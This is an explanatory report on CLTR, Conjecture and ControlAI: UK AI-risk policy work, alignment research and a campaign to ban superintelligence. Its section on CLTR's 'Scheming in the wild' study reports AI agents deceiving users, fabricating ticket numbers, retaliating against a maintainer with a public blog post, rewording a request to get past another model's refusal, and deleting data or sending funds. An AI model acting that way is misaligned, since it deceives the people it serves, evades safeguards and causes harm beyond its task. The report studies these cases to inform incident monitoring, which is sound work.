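The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was founded on the idea that ministers and officials spend their time on this week's problems and neglect larger ones that have no deadline. It therefore tries to supply proposals that a busy department could adopt with little further work. It borrows methods from corporate risk management and from academic research on global catastrophes.

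CLTR publishes reports and policy recommendations, runs workshops and advises officials privately. According to the EA Forum profile, it also helps place experts in government. On a typical secondment, an outside specialist joins a department for some months and works under its managers, while keeping a job to return to. A specialist working with officials as they draft a strategy can correct a technical mistake that a published report would come too late to fix. Officials still decide what goes in, and the secondee usually can't discuss the drafts afterwards, so outsiders have little chance of finding out what a secondee changed or whether the department would have written the same thing anyway.

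Commissioned research is easier to trace because the published work normally names the funder. The clearest example is CLTR's study of misbehaving AI agents, which AISI paid for.

### From "Future Proof" to government strategy

CLTR's best-known early publication is *Future Proof*, a June 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Mercer and Dannreuther wrote it with nine others, including the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Jade Leung, who later became AISI's chief technology officer.

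The report recommended that one body be responsible for preparing for the full range of biological threats, and that companies selling custom-made DNA screen every order for dangerous pathogens. For risk in general, it proposed a chief risk officer for government and the "three lines of defence" system that banks use. Under that system, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team sets standards and challenges their work, and independent auditors check both.

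Parts of *Future Proof* later appeared in government policy. The Resilience Framework of December 2022 created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office to guide practice and set standards, which resembles the second line of defence but is a weaker post than a chief risk officer. In the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023, the government promised a lead minister for biosecurity who would report to Parliament. In October 2024 the science department asked DNA suppliers, in published guidance, to screen both orders and customers. The guidance was voluntary, whereas *Future Proof* had recommended that all DNA synthesis be screened.

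The resemblance is only weak evidence that CLTR caused the changes. Every department had just seen the consequences of poor preparation during Covid-19. A House of Lords committee also called for a government chief risk officer in December 2021, and biosecurity specialists had long known of the idea of DNA screening. CLTR may have influenced the committee as well as the government, or all three may have drawn on the same experts. In describing itself, CLTR says the government made "substantial progress" in the wake of Covid-19 and ChatGPT, but doesn't specify how much of that progress was due to its own work.

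CLTR's documented influence is narrower. It published specific proposals before the government adopted similar ones, and it had the contacts to get them to the right officials. Showing more would require the drafts, or an official willing to say where a particular commitment came from.

### The case for reporting AI incidents

In June 2024 CLTR proposed that Britain set up a national system for reporting AI incidents, or cases where an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Other industries already had such systems. Air accident investigators look into crashes and near misses, and the medicines regulator collects reports of side effects from doctors and patients. These bodies might hear of an AI failure in a plane or a hospital, but they might not hear of one in a general-purpose chatbot, so ministers could learn of a new kind of harm from the newspapers.

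CLTR recommended three steps, none of which required a new law to begin. First, the government would report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. Second, it would ask regulators where existing reporting had gaps. Third, the science department would build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database.

The government's response has been slow. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, which could have included a duty to report incidents, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would make operators of essential services report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours. That duty could cover an incident in which an AI agent disabled a power company's network, but only because of the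 damage to the network, so it would not cover an agent that lied to its user.

AISI's Challenge Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers, paid CLTR to build a prototype observatory for incidents in which people lose control of AI. The project was close to the monitoring CLTR had asked for. The grant is firm evidence that part of the government thought the idea worth testing. The observatory falls well short of a national system because it cannot require anyone to provide information.

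### Counting misbehaviour in ordinary use

The observatory's first major study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), appeared in spring 2026. It looked for AI misbehaviour that users had noticed and posted on X (formerly Twitter). Such cases avoid the evaluation awareness that weakens laboratory tests for scheming, as well as set-ups so contrived that the results reveal little about normal use.

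The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and screenshots and scored the strength of each post's evidence from 0 to 9.

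To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that was more plausibly scheming-related than innocent. The evidence could be partial, or the behaviour minor. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. They found 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

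The term "scheming-related" is much broader than "scheming". It includes AI systems that openly disobey their users, and systems that conceal something without pursuing an unintended aim. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one scored 8.

The incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. The agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

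Other cases involved plainer deception. A user asked an agent built on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. When Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, Claude Code reworded the request to say it was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

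Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, but some did serious damage. One agent deleted a company's online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work. Another, which controlled a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. The researchers acknowledge that incompetence may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming. The agent with the cryptocurrency was tricked, and one that wiped a user's hard drive had apparently misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache.

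### What the numbers can and cannot show

The number of incidents rose much faster than the amount of discussion:

| Measure | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts combining AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the rise came only from more people complaining about AI. But it doesn't show that the models became more inclined to misbehave, because nobody outside the developers knows how many times people used these systems without incident. If the use of agents grew fivefold, a constant rate of misbehaviour would produce about the same increase.

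The timing fits that explanation fairly well. Incidents averaged 2 a day in the first month, about 3.6 a day over the next three months, and 10 a day in the last. Several more capable agents were released in that last month, shortly after the arrival of OpenClaw, a free framework that let hobbyists give an agent access to their email and files. People were giving AI systems more chances to do damage. The models may also have changed, and the study can't separate the two effects.

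A second problem is the accuracy of the scoring. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is a good result, but the researchers had picked the posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for. In the real collection, only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule out that the model wrongly passes one irrelevant post in 400, which would produce some 460 false reports, about half of the 895.

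Screenshots can be forged, and users can leave out the instructions that provoked a strange answer. Some cases rest on the reasoning a model wrote down before answering, which doesn't always reflect how it reached the answer. The share of the 698 incidents that involved real scheming could therefore be small. But the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, because X has many programmers and few hospital managers among its users, employees often can't publish their company's transcripts, and users can't post about deceptions they don't notice.

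The study shows that such misalignment happens in many products and to many users, but it can't show how common it is, because the 698 cases came from an unknown number of conversations. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported that CLTR had found it to be "widespread".

The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, bringing the year's total to 1,664, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. July's figure was slightly below the 319 incidents of February and March, so if the method stayed the same, June was unusually quiet and July returned to the earlier level. Monthly counts that vary this much are more useful as a prompt to investigate than as a measure of danger.

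Such reports could still be valuable. Conventional databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, and one, the AI Incident Database, had captured only a small fraction of CLTR's cases. A sudden cluster of reports about one product could reach officials within hours, and they could then ask the developer for its internal records, which would supply the missing denominator.

### Does CLTR ask for too little?

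CLTR starts from what a government already wants, such as resilience after a pandemic, and proposes the next practical step. People who expect superintelligence soon may think such steps are far too small for the danger. CLTR itself warns that humans could hand control of important decisions to AI, and a pilot database is a small response to that risk. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence goes much further. Insiders may also learn to propose only what officials will accept, since an organisation that depends on access to officials has reason to avoid embarrassing them. Ministers can then point to a modest reform as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

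CLTR argues that "relatively small and inexpensive changes" can make disasters less likely and greatly improve the response to them. It compares resilience to insurance, which is worth buying even for someone who doubts that the house will burn down. An official who thinks superintelligence is decades away can still support incident reporting, and Britain can try out a policy that larger countries later copy. Modest measures can also prepare a government for drastic action. Shaffer Shane and colleagues imagine responses to an incident ranging from a meeting with the developer to the use of emergency powers, and a government could hardly use such powers well without a way of knowing that something had gone wrong.

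The disagreement is largely about whether there would be warnings before a disaster. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied near misses, and CLTR expects minor misbehaviour by AI agents to serve the same purpose. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, a cheap reporting system could give governments evidence and time to do more. It would help much less against a system that successfully hid its aims, because CLTR's method depends on users noticing misbehaviour.

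## Conjecture: an alignment start-up backed by venture capital

Conjecture tried to deal with hidden aims in AI systems before anyone used them, by designing systems that people could understand. This is one approach to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in London in March 2022, with five employees. By mid-2026 Leahy had stepped down as head of the company and was campaigning against superintelligence, and Conjecture had shown little public sign of new research for more than a year.

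### Founders and investors

Most of the first team came from EleutherAI, an online group Leahy had co-founded that built large language models and gave them away. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed to be the largest general-purpose language model that anyone could download. EleutherAI's leaders argued that open models would let more people do safety research. At Conjecture, Leahy took nearly the opposite approach, keeping the company's work secret by default in case a discovery helped others build more powerful AI.

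Conjecture (2022) named several backers when it announced its launch, including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Arthur Breitman, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Tezos, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were also on the list. Plural, a European venture capital firm, lists Conjecture among Ian Hogarth's investments. Hogarth later chaired the government taskforce that became AISI.

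The founders chose to be a company with products because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and still do the research they wanted. If many investors were interested, the founders could pick ones who supported the mission. They also kept complete control of the company. They had not yet decided what to sell, but a footnote to the launch announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, listed access to useful models, interpretability tools and online software as possibilities. The founders did not intend to build more capable models than anyone else had, and did not think they would need to do so to make a profit.

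Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and grew to at least 22 people. It wanted much more money and spent a lot of that year seeking it from funders who specialised in AI safety. In August it discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, which was Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and with about 15 people who could recommend grants on the fund's behalf.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so the field lost one of its largest donors and Conjecture lost a wealthy investor. The collapse probably doesn't explain the whole funding shortfall. In a review of its first eight months, published twelve days after the bankruptcy, Conjecture (2022) wrote that money for alignment had been scarce even before "recent events". It wished it had started on products and approached venture capitalists sooner.

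### The first eight months of research

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers can't explain a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. To address this well-known problem, Conjecture's interpretability team proposed using polytopes instead of neurons as the unit of analysis.

In a tiny network with two neurons, each either on or off for a given input, the four combinations of on and off divide the possible inputs into as many as four regions. Inside each region, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These regions are the polytopes, and a large network has an enormous number of them. The team found that polytopes mixed unrelated meanings less than neurons did, but it had no clear way to use polytopes to explain what a model was doing.

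Another project described language models as simulators. A model that continues an interview between a journalist and a politician writes both parts, and it need not have either speaker's aims. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask whether the model itself is honest, because it can play both honest and dishonest characters. The idea became popular, but Conjecture admitted that experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about such models, hadn't found it helpful.

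Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce radically different approaches to alignment. Its five participants learned a lot about the field, but the programme fell short of its goal, and Conjecture decided not to run it again soon. Conjecture had more success supporting other people's training programmes, legally hosting a London cohort of MATS and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety researchers need.

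Conjecture concluded that most of its own efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It believed it had slowed its research by polishing publications for too long, partly to impress funders. It planned to run shorter projects and publish rougher results.

Conjecture's most useful research was probably its work on sparse autoencoders, on which its interpretability team published early results in December 2022. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activity inside a model as a combination of a few items from a long list. Training penalises it for reconstructing the activity inaccurately and for using too many items at once. Ideally, each item then stands for one recognisable thing, which individual neurons often don't. Anthropic and others later applied the method to much larger models.

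By then Conjecture had changed direction. Many of its interpretability researchers left in 2023, including Lee Sharkey, lead author on the sparse autoencoder work, who went on to co-found Apollo Research.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture announced its new direction, cognitive emulation, in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. It planned to build AI that solves problems by the same steps a person would use, so that its developers could predict the limits of what the AI could do. A chess program, for instance, should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, and the AI would not copy the brain's neurons.

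Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most of a large language model is Magic. A cognitive emulation would use as little Magic as possible, and its developers would record where it remained. The system would also stay within roughly human abilities, because people have long experience managing human mistakes but almost none managing those of a superhuman machine.

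A shop's refund policy shows the difference. Suppose the shop accepts returns of unopened goods within 30 days. With one large model, the shop supplies the policy and the customer's email, and the model replies that it has approved the refund. If that was wrong, the shop can ask why, but the model's explanation may not match what happened inside it. A system in the spirit of cognitive emulation would split the job up:

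1. A small language model finds the purchase date in the email.
2. Ordinary code counts the days since then.
3. A second small model decides whether the customer opened the package, and passes unclear cases to a member of staff.
4. Ordinary code applies the policy and records each result.

If this system refunds a purchase after 45 days, an engineer can check the record to see whether the first model misread the date, and correct only that step. The two small models are still Magic, but each has a narrow job that is easy to test. No part of the system can email the customer's bank on its own.

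Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turned the idea into design rules, under which developers should avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents, big systems that nobody can inspect, and training that shapes a system's whole behaviour at once. The company hoped to replace the risk of AI pursuing its own aims with the more familiar risk of people misusing a tool, which it did not promise to prevent. It also hoped that systems built this way would eventually be good enough to help solve the rest of the alignment problem.

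The refund example is easy because the policy is already written down, but nobody can list all the steps by which a scientist spots a promising idea. Conjecture acknowledged that much human intuition was Magic too. It also accepted that its path to general AI would be slower, and compared Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work, with the simpler and much stronger AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

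Readers raised several objections in the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*. One called the plan a wish rather than a research agenda, because Conjecture had withheld the technical details to avoid helping its rivals. Another thought it resembled the hand-built AI that deep learning had overtaken. Several asked how it could compete with ordinary models, and one wondered whether Conjecture was counting on governments to ban the alternatives. A more technical objection was that a system made of understandable parts can still behave in ways nobody understands when they interact. The plan's defenders replied that the field had few good ideas and should try some unusual ones, even if most would fail.

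### What Conjecture built

Conjecture launched its first product, a speech-to-text tool called Verbalize, in early 2023. It competed with several established services and with Whisper, a free model from OpenAI.

In February 2024, Leahy reported in *Conjecture* (2024) that the company had 20 staff, was "all in" on cognitive emulation and had begun working with its first business customers. It was combining specially trained language models with ordinary software to build components that performed simple mental tasks perfectly. A cognitive emulation might be worse than GPT-4 at writing poetry, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

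Even small error rates matter because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. Leahy didn't give an error rate for any step or sequence, or compare the blocks with GPT-4 on the same tasks. He also didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't check whether the blocks were as reliable as he claimed.

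By December 2024, cognitive emulation had become a more distant goal. In *Conjecture*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out five phases of work and put it last, although they had already done some research on it. The first phase was Tactics, an online service for building software that uses language models. A user could create a working program with one line asking for "a random fluffy mammal", and Tactics would handle the database, security and other chores. Leahy and Alfour explained that such chores had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had.

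The second phase was CTAC, a programming language designed around language models, which existed only as an early version. In the third, AI systems would learn new skills by writing short programs that people could read. The inspiration was Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing and reusing such programs. Some of Voyager's programs were sensible, but others were clumsy, such as one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture wanted to stop clumsy programs from building up.

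The fourth phase was highly speculative. Conjecture wanted to train an "empty" language model that had learned patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers could then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. Such a model might be able to help write software without having learned human psychology from programmers' comments. Conjecture could not afford to train one, so it studied ways to add knowledge to existing models instead. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress in this work but gave no measurements.

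The same month, Conjecture published guides to making a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft with Tactics.

### The critique of 2023

In June 2023 a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on an internet forum, after showing the company a draft. They advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to withhold funding until Conjecture improved its governance.

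The critics judged that all of Conjecture's public research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind of academic publication in the field. They thought Conjecture's researchers often left their assumptions unclear and picked favourable examples, and that the company had hired too many people before finding a promising line of research. One researcher who defended Conjecture replied that rough reports on two-week projects were never meant to be finished papers, and that the work on sparse autoencoders had already led several independent researchers to change direction. He was right about the value of that work, but Conjecture had conceded that most of its other early research had achieved little.

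The second set of criticisms concerned money. The critics said that the founders held most of the votes and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, and they saw no clear plan for handling conflicts between profit and safety. A successful product might attract competitors with better models. Conjecture would then have to either train equally powerful models, adding to the race between developers, or rent them, helping to fund the companies it considered dangerous. The critics suggested a rule transferring the founders' voting power to an independent board once the company reached a certain size or general AI seemed close.

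The critics wrote that Leahy had claimed in 2019, as an undergraduate, to have reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 model, although his version was much weaker. He had publicly admitted the mistake. They also blamed him for speeding up the AI race, because Stability AI, a developer of image and language models, had recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI. Citing confidential sources, they alleged that Conjecture stressed products to investors and safety to charitable funders, and that it exaggerated its standing in the field to officials. Readers could not check those allegations. The researcher who defended Conjecture had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about the risk of catastrophe.

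Conjecture called the critics' draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak, but complained that the critics had ignored its current work and drawn on confidential discussions with FTX's fund. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material was public or their own opinion. They softened the tone and removed two details, but kept their main conclusions.

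Conjecture also thought the dispute was really about strategy. Many Bay Area safety researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, or recommended jobs there, and Conjecture accused these companies of deliberately building superintelligence. It argued that anyone worried about a race should push for a ban. This argument was a serious reason to distrust the critics' career advice, which favoured those companies' safety teams over Conjecture, but it did not explain who could restrain Conjecture's own founders.

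### From research to politics

At first the founders doubted that they could get AI developers to coordinate. They changed their minds within eight months, and by mid-2023 the company was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Leahy attended the British government's AI Safety Summit that November.

*The Compendium*, a book-length online essay published in October 2024, made politics central. Leahy and Alfour wrote it for the general public with Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, who had both worked at Conjecture, and Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI. They argued that several companies were racing to build AI that could replace and then destroy humanity, and that technical safety research was nowhere near ready. They urged readers to press for political action. If they were right about how little time was left, a small company's slow, careful alternative would probably arrive too late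 unless governments stopped the race first.

Leahy was Conjecture's chief executive until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Endole lists him as Conjecture's chief executive, which seems out of date, though he may still be its legal director, a separate role. In August 2026 he was arguing for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, according to Ashby's *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026). He cited the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that developers could not contain their systems.

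Conjecture's current state is much less clear. The latest staff count it has published appears to be 20, from February 2024. In August 2026 its introduction to cognitive emulation was still on its website, but linked to no articles newer than December 2024. The company may be working privately, as its secrecy policy would allow, or it may have largely stopped. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a cognitive emulation that can do the difficult research Conjecture wanted it for.

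### Venture capital and long-term research

At first, venture capital gave Conjecture's founders much of what they had hoped for. They raised about $10 million without a product, hired more than 20 people, and kept control of the company. But investors who can't outvote a founder can still refuse to invest more, and a start-up usually needs sales or a popular product to persuade them. Conjecture began building a product team within eight months.

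Alignment research is hard to sell because a method that makes AI safer does the most good if every developer can copy it, which leaves its inventor with little to charge for. Sparse autoencoders spread through such copying, and Conjecture had no obvious way to profit from them. Cognitive emulation was a sensible attempt to get around the problem, since businesses will pay for reliable software. But a customer who wants ten simple tasks done correctly has no reason to pay for an empty language model, and Conjecture had not found anyone else to pay for one by the time of its 2024 plan.

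Charitable funding hadn't worked well for Conjecture either. It had spent months making its research look attractive to safety funders, most of whom gave less than it wanted or nothing. Investors were not solely to blame for the changes of direction, because the founders had their own doubts about the early research and came to believe that politics was more urgent. The founders' control of the company protected the research from investors, but it also meant nobody could overrule them when they moved away from interpretability just as that work was becoming useful.

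## ControlAI and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

ControlAI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban its development in Britain. The government refused to support the bill, and MPs had apparently not debated it by early December. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began writing to British politicians in December 2024. Within two years, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back a ban.

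### From Conjecture to "A Narrow Path"

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 after leading policy work at Conjecture, and the two organisations have stayed close. Miotti co-wrote *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy, who now works for ControlAI. ControlAI's early campaigns were about the 2023 AI Safety Summit and deepfakes.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and three co-authors published online in October 2024, sets out a much larger aim. In its first phase, countries would pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would also forbid AI that improves other AI or can escape the environment its developers run it in, and would require a licence for powerful models. In the second phase, a treaty and new international institutions would keep the arrangement from collapsing when a country saw an advantage in cheating. In the third, scientists would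 learn enough about intelligence to build very powerful AI that people could control.

The ban is therefore a way to gain time, and its value depends on what researchers could do with 20 years. The delay could help a great deal if they can solve the problem of control through theory and experiments on weaker systems, but if the most important things can be learned only from systems close to the forbidden ones, the world might not be much better prepared when the ban ends.

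ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, according to a study on the EA Forum by lgonza and a co-author. About three of them briefed British politicians. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI has also begun briefing politicians in Germany.

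### How the campaign wins signatures

ControlAI starts by emailing politicians who have probably never heard of it. If a politician agrees to meet, an adviser explains why superintelligence might cause human extinction and asks them to sign a short statement. ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak publicly, and later to act in Parliament, such as by requesting a debate or proposing an amendment. A job notice in *February AI policy update* (Boyd-Wallis, 2026) described the adviser's core work as briefing members of both houses and all parties.

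Each signature makes the next one easier to get, because politicians afraid of looking foolish can see colleagues from other parties on the list. The statement's wording also helps. Signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs want the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They praise specialised AI for science and medicine, say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Sobel reminded Labour members in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) that the party's manifesto had promised rules for AI models.

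A Labour MP could therefore sign without departing from party policy. The statement does not ask for a ban, so fewer politicians had agreed to one than had signed.

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 politicians had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met an adviser later signed.

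That is a high rate for such an alarming message, though people who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Meetings also don't account for all the signatures. If each of the 160 meetings was with one politician who hadn't signed, a 48.5% success rate would yield about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come by email or before a meeting.

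Members of the public play a smaller part. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for contacting politicians. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Advisers secured far more signatures per hour than subscribers did per email, but the emails cost ControlAI very little.

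The campaign has had much less contact with ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers at the science department held nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since ministers need to talk to companies about investment and public services, but it means that ControlAI was mostly persuading people who could ask for a policy but not adopt it.

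### Was it unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked its speed of recruitment at or near the top. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on their draft. The two authors disclosed all of this and asked readers to look for mistakes.

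Their ranking depends heavily on who counts as a lawmaker. About 47 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in only 12 months. These figures, worked out from the study's totals, include its two other closest comparisons:

| Campaign | MPs | All lawmakers | Months | MPs per month | All lawmakers per month |
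|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 47 | 125 | 16 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 246 | about 66 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI is slightly ahead of the People's Pledge in recruiting politicians if peers and members of devolved legislatures count, but far behind if only MPs do. It recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour. Accounting for staff numbers doesn't improve ControlAI's position, because the People's Pledge had three to five people working on Parliament and Zero Hour had one or two. There are good reasons to count peers, who can amend bills and start debates, but counting devolved members is harder to justify because they can't vote on Westminster laws.

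A smaller error in the study also favours ControlAI. The study puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. That is about the combined membership of the two houses at Westminster, so the study seems to include devolved members among the signatories but leave their legislatures out of the total.

ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge or Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. The People's Pledge began with a majority of the public on its side and a group of rebellious Conservative MPs who already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, a coalition of more than 100 charities, and about 200,000 members of the public writing to their MPs. It also asked less of MPs, because most of its signatures were on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition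 that MPs can sign with almost no consequences. When ControlAI began, hardly any politician anywhere had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

The older campaigns got the Climate Change Act in 2008 and the referendum in 2016, and ControlAI has not had a comparable result. lgonza and the co-author still concluded that ControlAI was among the most cost-effective options for donors worried about extinction. Their figures can't support that conclusion, because they compared staff numbers without giving ControlAI's budget and measured signatures rather than reductions in risk. A fairer reading is that a very small team made an unfamiliar subject respectable among British politicians in less than a year and a half.

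### PauseAI UK

PauseAI UK also wants politicians to restrain AI developers, but it relies more on public protest. It is the British branch of a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, so it is not one of the organisations founded in London. PauseAI calls for an international pause in training the most powerful models until developers can show that these models are safe. In June 2025 its supporters demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and that summer about 60 British politicians signed its letter accusing Google of breaking a promise on safety testing.

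The two groups' methods overlap in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records the MP who opened a debate on AI safety thanking Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for help in preparing it. PauseAI UK relies largely on volunteers, whereas ControlAI pays policy specialists, so PauseAI UK can probably run a campaign for much less money. It is unclear how much either group spends to win over one politician. Demonstrations may attract people who would never read a policy paper, but they can make a cautious MP less willing to be associated with the cause.

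### The shutdown amendment

ControlAI first tried to change British law with a measure more modest than a ban. On 18 March 2026, Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help.

The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system during an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. Ministers would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. The proposed definition of superintelligence, given in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, was AI that can by itself compromise national security,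 escape human oversight and upset international stability.

The power would have been useful against an AI system running on British computers that its owner could not or would not stop, provided someone noticed the emergency in time. It would have done little about a system running abroad, or one that had already copied itself elsewhere. People could support the proposal without believing in superintelligence, because a data centre being used to attack the power grid is worth switching off whatever software it runs.

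The amendment could be considered at the bill's report stage in the Commons, when all MPs can propose changes. UK Parliament's list of stages suggests this was on 16 June 2026. The amendment doesn't seem to have succeeded. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the bill's main provisions. It mentions tougher rules for essential services, the inclusion of data centres and faster reporting of attacks, but no power to shut down AI.

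### What the bill would prohibit

The bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September went much further. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted almost identical wording when the bill reached Parliament.

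Under this definition, an AI system that far surpassed every mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the state, while a system with quite narrow abilities could be illegal if they were enough to paralyse the police.

Waiting until somebody has built such a system would defeat the purpose of the law, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources.** These are measurable inputs to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power, meaning the specialised chips that run AI, and could add others.
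- **Skills.** These are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The draft names breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into causing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has a skill only if it can use it without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants.** These are scientific goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, the automation of AI research, in which AI systems choose and carry out much of the work of improving AI.

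Developing superintelligence deliberately or recklessly would be a crime, as would deploying it, operating it, or intentionally working on an accelerant. A person could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. The court would have to confiscate the models, data, code and equipment involved and normally have them destroyed.

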